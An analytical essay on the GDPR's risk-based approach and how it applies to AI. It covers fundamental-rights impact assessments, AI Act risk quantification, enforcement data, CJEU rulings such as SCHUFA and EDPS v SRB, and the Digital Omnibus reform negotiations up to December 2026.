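"Probability" also covers both uncertainty about events and uncertainty about how a court would rule. A hospital knows that a leak of its patient records would be serious, but not whether one will happen, and better security makes it less likely. The maker of the fall detector may know exactly what its device will do, but not whether a court would accept it, so its estimate of probability is a guess about a legal judgment. Yeung and Bygrave define borderline cases mainly by legal uncertainty, and do not separate it from the uncertainty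 about events that Allhoff's lake illustrates.

### Two meanings of "risk-based"

The GDPR's risk-based approach concerns a controller's duties to other people. The European Data Protection Board's predecessor called it a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance". Yeung and Bygrave warn against confusing it with risk-based regulation, which regulators use to decide where to use limited staff and money. An authority that cannot inspect every company may concentrate on those that most threaten its own objectives.

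A small clinic with records of psychiatric treatment owes its patients strict safeguards, even if the data protection authority focuses on larger organisations and will probably never inspect it. Researchers on regulation distinguish risks to society from risks to an institution, such as damage to a regulator's reputation. Companies can confuse these two kinds of risk by assessing their own risk of a fine when the GDPR requires them to assess the risk to people.

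### Whether controllers can make the assessment

Yeung and Bygrave give four reasons why controllers may be badly equipped for this task:

- The rights in the EU Charter are abstract, and people with no training in them may struggle to understand them.
- Controllers have to consider the rights of people in general, including people whose data they do not hold.
- Human rights law mainly binds states, so many companies and charities have little experience of it.
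- The GDPR gives three examples of high-risk processing, but its guidance deals mostly with sources of risk and much less with consequences or how to assess them.

Later evidence comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Its researchers interviewed 38 people between summer 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 26 worked for organisations that developed or used AI systems, and 12 were experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, with examples from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also heard from 18 members of the public.

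None of the organisations developing or using AI assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks. They were more aware of discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a similar report in 2020, but they often missed the right most closely connected to their work. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, and nobody working on law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

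One provider had developed software that detects dialects, which can help officials work out where an asylum seeker comes from. The provider saw no risk to the right to asylum, though it later said the result might influence the asylum decision. An expert explained that if the software got a dialect wrong, officials would presume the applicant was lying.

These findings fit the first reason well, since the interviewees knew privacy and discrimination better than the rest of the Charter. The third reason looks too narrow, because the sample included public institutions, which human rights law has always bound, and they did no better. FRA also cites a Dutch pilot of a rights assessment for algorithms, in which some government organisations lacked the necessary expertise. The study provides less evidence about the second reason, because it did not separately examine the rights of people whose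 data the systems never used.

The sample was small and not representative, and the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems did not yet apply. But the GDPR had applied for six years by then and already required controllers to consider risks to rights in general. The concentration on data protection suggests that many organisations had settled on the narrow reading of Article 35 allowed by the ambiguity Gellert describes.

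Some of this ignorance can be fixed. One expert worked for a company whose assessment tool covers 50 fundamental rights. The company first asks what a system does and where its client will use it, then excludes irrelevant rights. Several interviewees wanted templates and training. These would help an organisation to notice that a right is affected, but not to judge how serious the interference is or whether it is justified.

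### Measuring rights under the AI Act

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Smuha and Yeung object that providers decide what is acceptable while other people bear the risk.

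They also doubt that technical standards can help much. Inspectors can observe and measure the dangers of chemicals or machinery, but fundamental rights are "political constructs", and whether someone has infringed one depends on the right and the local context. Yet the rules of CENELEC, one of the bodies writing the standards, require "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". When the Commission's expert group on AI tested an assessment list, most respondents were mystified at being asked to consider fundamental rights.

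A test can measure part of the problem, such as whether recruitment software rejects women more often than men. But whether the difference is unjustified depends on the job and the reasons for the rejections, which no general threshold can capture. The standards bodies are still preparing the standard on risk management and have not yet settled how providers should handle this.

Gasiola and colleagues cite the 2021 article as part of the case against quantifying rights, and reply that quantification and rights are compatible. They argue that the AI Act first weighs possible harm to rights against a system's purpose, and then weighs the remaining risk against the burden that regulation places on companies and authorities. The ban on software that infers workers' emotions is an example of the first step, because it exempts medical and safety purposes.

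Gasiola and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to calculate risk by multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adding up the results, because this can hide rare disasters. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000, and another has a 50% chance of causing a harm of severity 10. The expected harms are 1 and 5, so the second system looks riskier, although the first could do 100 times as much damage.

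They therefore propose a "severity-first" method, in which an assessor considers severity first and estimates probability only for systems above a certain threshold. They find this order in the AI Act. Its ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions, does not depend on how likely harm is. The Act also lists many other uses as high-risk, then lets a provider argue that its own system poses no significant risk.

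The method also needs a scale of severity. Money can measure harm to property but not harm to free expression or democracy, and the Commission said in 2021 that it could not put a monetary value on the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights. Courts do sometimes award damages, and one ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his data outside the EU. But that sum compensates one person afterwards, and does not show how many such transfers would be acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences instead, for example as low, medium, high or very high.

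A ranking is easier to defend than a price, but it allows less arithmetic. Their balancing method still refers to "expected risk", which requires multiplying probability by severity. If "medium" counts as 2 and "high" as 3, a 50% chance of a medium interference (1.0) is worse than a 10% chance of a high one (0.3). If "high" counts as 100, the order reverses (1.0 against 10). Both sets of numbers fit the same ranking, so someone has to choose between them by judging the value of rights.

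The balancing is also less strict than the boundary that Yeung and Bygrave describe. Gasiola and colleagues argue that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, which comes close to the rule that clear violations cannot proceed. But they add that if the probability of such harm is very low, the system may still move from the banned category to the high-risk one. That may be a correct reading of the AI Act, but it does not show that the Act protects rights as well as it should.

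Others have proposed more practical methods. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements of a model template for the rights assessment that the AI Act requires of some organisations using high-risk systems. MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents a tool that combines a questionnaire with a matrix and scores the risk to each Charter right by severity and probability. Scoring each right separately avoids adding a risk to privacy to a risk to the right to a fair trial, but each score still begins as someone's qualitative judgment. According to Gasiola and colleagues, Malgieri and Santos would include how the affected people perceive an interference, which a provider cannot learn from its own data.

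Providers have a reason to choose a method of estimating probability that gives a low result, a danger Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". If a chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming someone in each conversation, its provider can call the risk tiny, even though we should expect about ten people to be harmed over a million conversations. A provider could also collect very little data, observe no harm, and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability in several ways, so that a provider cannot just pick the most convenient one.

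On this point they are close to Smuha and Yeung, who doubt that precise measurement is possible but do not deny that some interferences are worse than others. Both distrust a system that lets the provider choose how to measure the risk and then judge whether the result is acceptable.

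## Authorities, courts and reform from 2021 to December 2026

### The authorities' power and their mandate

Controllers that cannot tell what the GDPR requires usually look to their data protection authority. Yeung and Bygrave count more than 20 tasks for these authorities in Article 57 and 26 powers in Article 58. An authority largely decides for itself when to use these powers, and in 2021 few court rulings limited how it interpreted the law. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines are advisory, but judges and specialists give them considerable weight.

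Data protection authorities supervise government departments as well as companies, so EU law requires them to be independent of governments. This creates a problem of legitimacy, because unelected bodies make decisions that help some people at the expense of others, such as forbidding a hospital to share records with researchers. Scholars of regulation have suggested that such bodies can earn acceptance through expertise or public participation. Yeung and Bygrave think the authorities rely mainly on expertise, in an area of law that few outsiders understand. Courts can also review the authorities' decisions.

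An authority's expertise helps only if it has enough staff to give guidance in time. The early complaints about slow and inconsistent guidance therefore threatened the authorities' standing. Even prompt guidance may not persuade everyone, because the law also requires authorities to promote data protection, and a company that dislikes a guideline can attribute it to bias.

Yeung and Bygrave add that people commonly regard the Irish and UK authorities as relatively friendly to business and government, and the French, Spanish and German ones as relatively hostile. They call this an "impression" and admit it is difficult to document.

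### The enforcement record

Fines have grown greatly since the law's first nine months, when they totalled just under €56 million. In its second review of the GDPR, in July 2024, the European Commission counted more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. The law firm DLA Piper later put the total since May 2018 at €7.1 billion, according to *Europe's GDPR cops dished out 1.2B in fines last year*.

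A few very large fines make up much of the total value of fines. In 2025 the authorities issued 2,161 fines, 499 of them in Germany, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. The Board (2026) put their value at €1.15 billion. Ireland accounted for €530.8 million of this, according to PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026), and nearly all of that was a €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring users' data to China. The other 2,160 fines averaged a little under €300,000. Companies have appealed against some of these fines, so the final amounts may be lower.

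Ireland's fines mostly reflect where the companies have their headquarters, so they don't necessarily contradict its reputation for being friendly to business. Other authorities also influenced the largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023. The Irish authority had proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States, without a fine. Several other authorities objected, and the Board instructed the Irish authority to impose one.

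Most cases end without a fine. The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calculated in 2025 from official statistics that about 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 had led to a fine. The order of magnitude is plausible, since the Commission's review reported more than 100,000 complaints a year. The low share doesn't prove that authorities are lenient, because some complaints are unfounded and an authority may settle others by getting a company to answer a customer's request.

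Staff shortages probably explain part of it. In 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published interviews with 70 representatives of authorities from all 27 member states. Many said they lacked resources, and that handling complaints left them too little time for investigations of their own.

The Board's secretariat, which drafts guidelines and supports the national authorities, has a similar problem. According to the Board's *Clarity in action* (2026), the secretariat had a 2025 budget of €8.8 million and 47 staff, including shared administrative staff. Its head said that staffing no longer matched its needs, though an increase was due in 2026. To make compliance easier, the Board is also preparing templates for organisations under its Helsinki Statement of July 2025, and it has begun publishing plain-language summaries of its guidelines.

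### Cross-border cases

Cooperation between authorities increased from 2024 to 2025. The Board's register gained 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350. Authorities also began 1,299 procedures under the lead-authority system, known as the "one-stop shop", up from 982 according to a legal note on Mondaq. The 2025 procedures led to 572 final decisions.

The Board issued no binding decisions to settle disputes between authorities in 2024 or 2025, and it takes this as a sign of growing agreement. That may be right, but authorities may instead have avoided disputes, or fewer contentious cases may have reached the final stage.

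A regulation that the EU adopted in November 2025 is meant to speed up these cases. Until now, each authority has largely followed its own country's procedures, so a complaint that was admissible in Austria might stall in Ireland. The new rules make several changes:

- Every authority must apply the same test of whether a cross-border complaint is admissible.
- The lead authority must send the others a summary of the main issues early on, so that disagreements come out before it has finished its investigation.
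- The company and the complainant both get a chance to respond to preliminary findings.
- The lead authority normally has 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. A simplified procedure has a 12-month limit.

These rules apply from 2 April 2027, so they cannot have affected any of the figures above. They set deadlines for the authorities but provide no extra staff.

### The courts and "symbolic" law

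Courts face less pressure than the authorities, because nobody expects them to issue quick guidance and they are less open to the charge of favouring privacy. However, they can rule only on the disputes that reach them. Yeung and Bygrave note that the EU's Court of Justice had heard many cases on privacy and data protection but very few on free expression, which could make the Court appear to favour privacy.

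In Yeung and Bygrave's account, the Court and the authorities support each other. The Court has defended the authorities' independence and expects them to use it to protect people's rights. By 2021, though, some campaigners were going straight to court, partly because courts could award compensation and partly because the authorities were short of staff.

Yeung and Bygrave see the Court's most important role as answering the charge that data protection law is "symbolic". The sociologist Vilhelm Aubert used this term in 1966 for laws that appear to change things but mostly preserve existing practice, and critics applied the idea to data protection principles in 1980. Yeung and Bygrave cite three rulings in reply. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court held that people can require a search engine to remove some results for their name. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law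 that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications. In *Schrems I* (2015), it struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States.

These rulings had real consequences, so the law is not *merely* symbolic, but they provide less evidence about ordinary controllers. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed 125 empirical studies of EU data protection law published up to March 2022. In one, companies' privacy policies had clearly improved after the GDPR but were still vague about people's rights and about sharing data with the police. Much of the research relied on self-reports or public documents, which reveal little about what a company does with data. Li and colleagues warn against judging the whole law by its effect on large technology companies, or calling it simply a success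 or a failure.

Recent litigation supports the worry that open-ended rules suit companies with large legal budgets. The Board was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp had brought nine of them, and TikTok one. These figures indicate which companies can afford to litigate, but they don't measure how often those companies win.

The Irish authority had brought three more court challenges after the Board told it to investigate Meta's services further. It argued that the Board had no power to give that instruction. The EU's General Court disagreed in January 2025. The ruling strengthened the authorities as a group in relation to the Irish authority, which leads most of the cases on large technology companies.

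### The prediction of durability

Yeung and Bygrave's main prediction is that the GDPR will cope well with new technology. Its open wording burdens firms in the short term but lets authorities and courts adapt the law without new legislation. Its duties are also triggered by the processing of personal data, whatever the technology, so they should not become obsolete when a particular technology does. Yeung and Bygrave make this second point cautiously, saying that this trigger "may provide greater resilience".

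AI provides a separate test of each reason. Courts can interpret an open term such as "fairness" broadly enough to cover a new practice, but only if the practice involves personal data.

The Court's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 shows how it interprets the GDPR's open wording. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, but SCHUFA said it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision.

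The Court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not count as having made a decision. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions developed from one in the 1995 Directive, and the Court applied it to modern scoring without any change to the text. Firms still have to work out how much reliance counts as strong.

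### Where the trigger stops

Training an AI model on personal data clearly involves processing that data, but it is less clear whether the finished model contains any. A language model stores its training as billions of numbers, and nobody can look up a person in them as they could in a file. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that such models do not store personal data. But a model can reproduce a phone number or an address from its training text in response to certain questions.

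The Board took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024, which it issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The developer must be able to document its claim that the model is anonymous, for example with the results of attempted attacks on it.

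This keeps many models within the law, but a model may pass the test one year and fail it the next if researchers find a better extraction method. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

The Court's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) also limits when data protection law applies. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

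The Court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. It also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on the SRB's own position, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte whether or not the data were personal for Deloitte. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

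Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to an AI developer that cannot identify the patients. The hospital must comply with the GDPR when it shares the records, but the developer may not have to. In that case, the developer would not need to carry out an impact assessment for training its model, even though it knows far more than the hospital about what the model will do.

Data processing can harm people even if nobody is identifiable at any stage. A bus company could use anonymous ticket data to predict which districts will bring in little money in the evenings, and then cut services there. Residents without cars would suffer, but the GDPR would not apply to the prediction. If a bank used a model trained on anonymous data to assess a named applicant, the GDPR would apply once the bank entered the applicant's details.

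Yang and Yan (2026), in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, argue that data protection law is better suited to collective harms than privacy law, because it regulates the infrastructure through which personal data flows, while privacy law mainly shields individuals from intrusion. They want data protection to rely less on individual control and more on institutional accountability, independent oversight and public participation in monitoring. This fits Yeung and Bygrave's comparison with environmental law, and public participation could also ease the authorities' legitimacy problem. The proposal would not help the bus passengers, though, because the duties would still apply only where personal data is involved. The AI Act can apply to some systems that hold no personal data, but only for the uses it covers.

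### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package's amendments to the AI Act have become law, but those to the GDPR have not. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) separate the package's administrative simplifications from its more substantive changes, and the GDPR proposals include both.

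The most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. This resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. However, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, the Board and the EDPS said in a joint opinion of February 2026 that the change would narrow the scope of data protection and could create legal uncertainty.

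The Commission proposed an article confirming that AI developers can rely on "legitimate interest". This legal basis allows a controller to process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate reason, needs the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Opinion 28/2024 had already accepted that AI developers could use this basis if they met these conditions. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data, such as health records, that remains in training data despite efforts to keep it out.

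The proposed change to impact assessments was more administrative. Each national authority now lists the kinds of processing that require an assessment. The Commission proposed a single EU list, another list of processing that needs none, and a common template and method. The Board would draft these and the Commission would adopt them.

A list would help firms that assess everything because they cannot tell when the duty applies. In Diver's terms, it is more transparent and accessible than the phrase "high risk", but it may miss a dangerous use nobody has thought of. The Commission, which has a policy of promoting the data economy, would also make the final decision on documents drafted by independent authorities.

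The Council of the European Union agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes. The position does not undo *EDPS v SRB*. France, in comments published in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), welcomed keeping the definition as the Court interprets it in its most recent case law. The Commission and the Council therefore differ less than they appear to.

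The Council also kept an article on AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically presume that an AI company's interests outweigh people's rights, even for old chats and social media posts. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), gives a milder description, in which training would be lawful where it is in a company's legitimate interest, still under Article 6 and with a right to object. If the ordinary balancing test in Article 6 survives, noyb's description is too strong, but a law that names AI training as a legitimate interest would make it harder for an individual to win under that test.

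Business groups wanted larger changes. In June 2026, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise published *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*, in which it urged member states to stop the draft then before the Council and return to the Commission's original ambition. DIGITALEUROPE and more than 30 associations also signed a joint appeal. The Council then postponed its decision after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia still voted against the October text, and Rudl reports that Germany had wanted its effects studied first.

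The European Parliament has not agreed a position. Ermert reported in *Digital "Omnibus"* that almost all its political groups criticised the proposals early in 2026. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Rudl wrote in October that Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. On 7 December 2026, the Swedish confederation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Svenskt Näringsliv is lobbying on the proposal and is so far the only source for the pause. Final negotiations with the Council can begin only once Parliament has a position.

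### Whether reform counts against the prediction

Yeung and Bygrave predicted that technology would not quickly overtake the GDPR, but not that politicians would leave it unchanged. The existing text already applied to credit scoring and to the training of AI models. If it had been too outdated to cover AI, companies would have had little reason to ask for changes. The dispute over the Omnibus is mainly about how strict the law should be, which is a conflict between its two aims of protecting rights and letting data flow.

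Yeung and Bygrave thought these two aims could also be a strength, since each gives different interests a reason to defend the law. The negotiations offer some support for this. Member states that wanted lighter rules for AI also refused to rewrite the definition the whole law depends on.

The article on AI is harder to reconcile with the prediction. It would name a particular technology in a law that had mostly avoided doing so, and its supporters want it because the open wording left developers unsure whether they could lawfully train AI models. Opinion 28/2024 answered only part of that question, more than six years after the GDPR began to apply, and its test has to be applied case by case. Authorities and courts can adapt open wording to a new technology, but they may take years to do so, and legislators may change the law before then.
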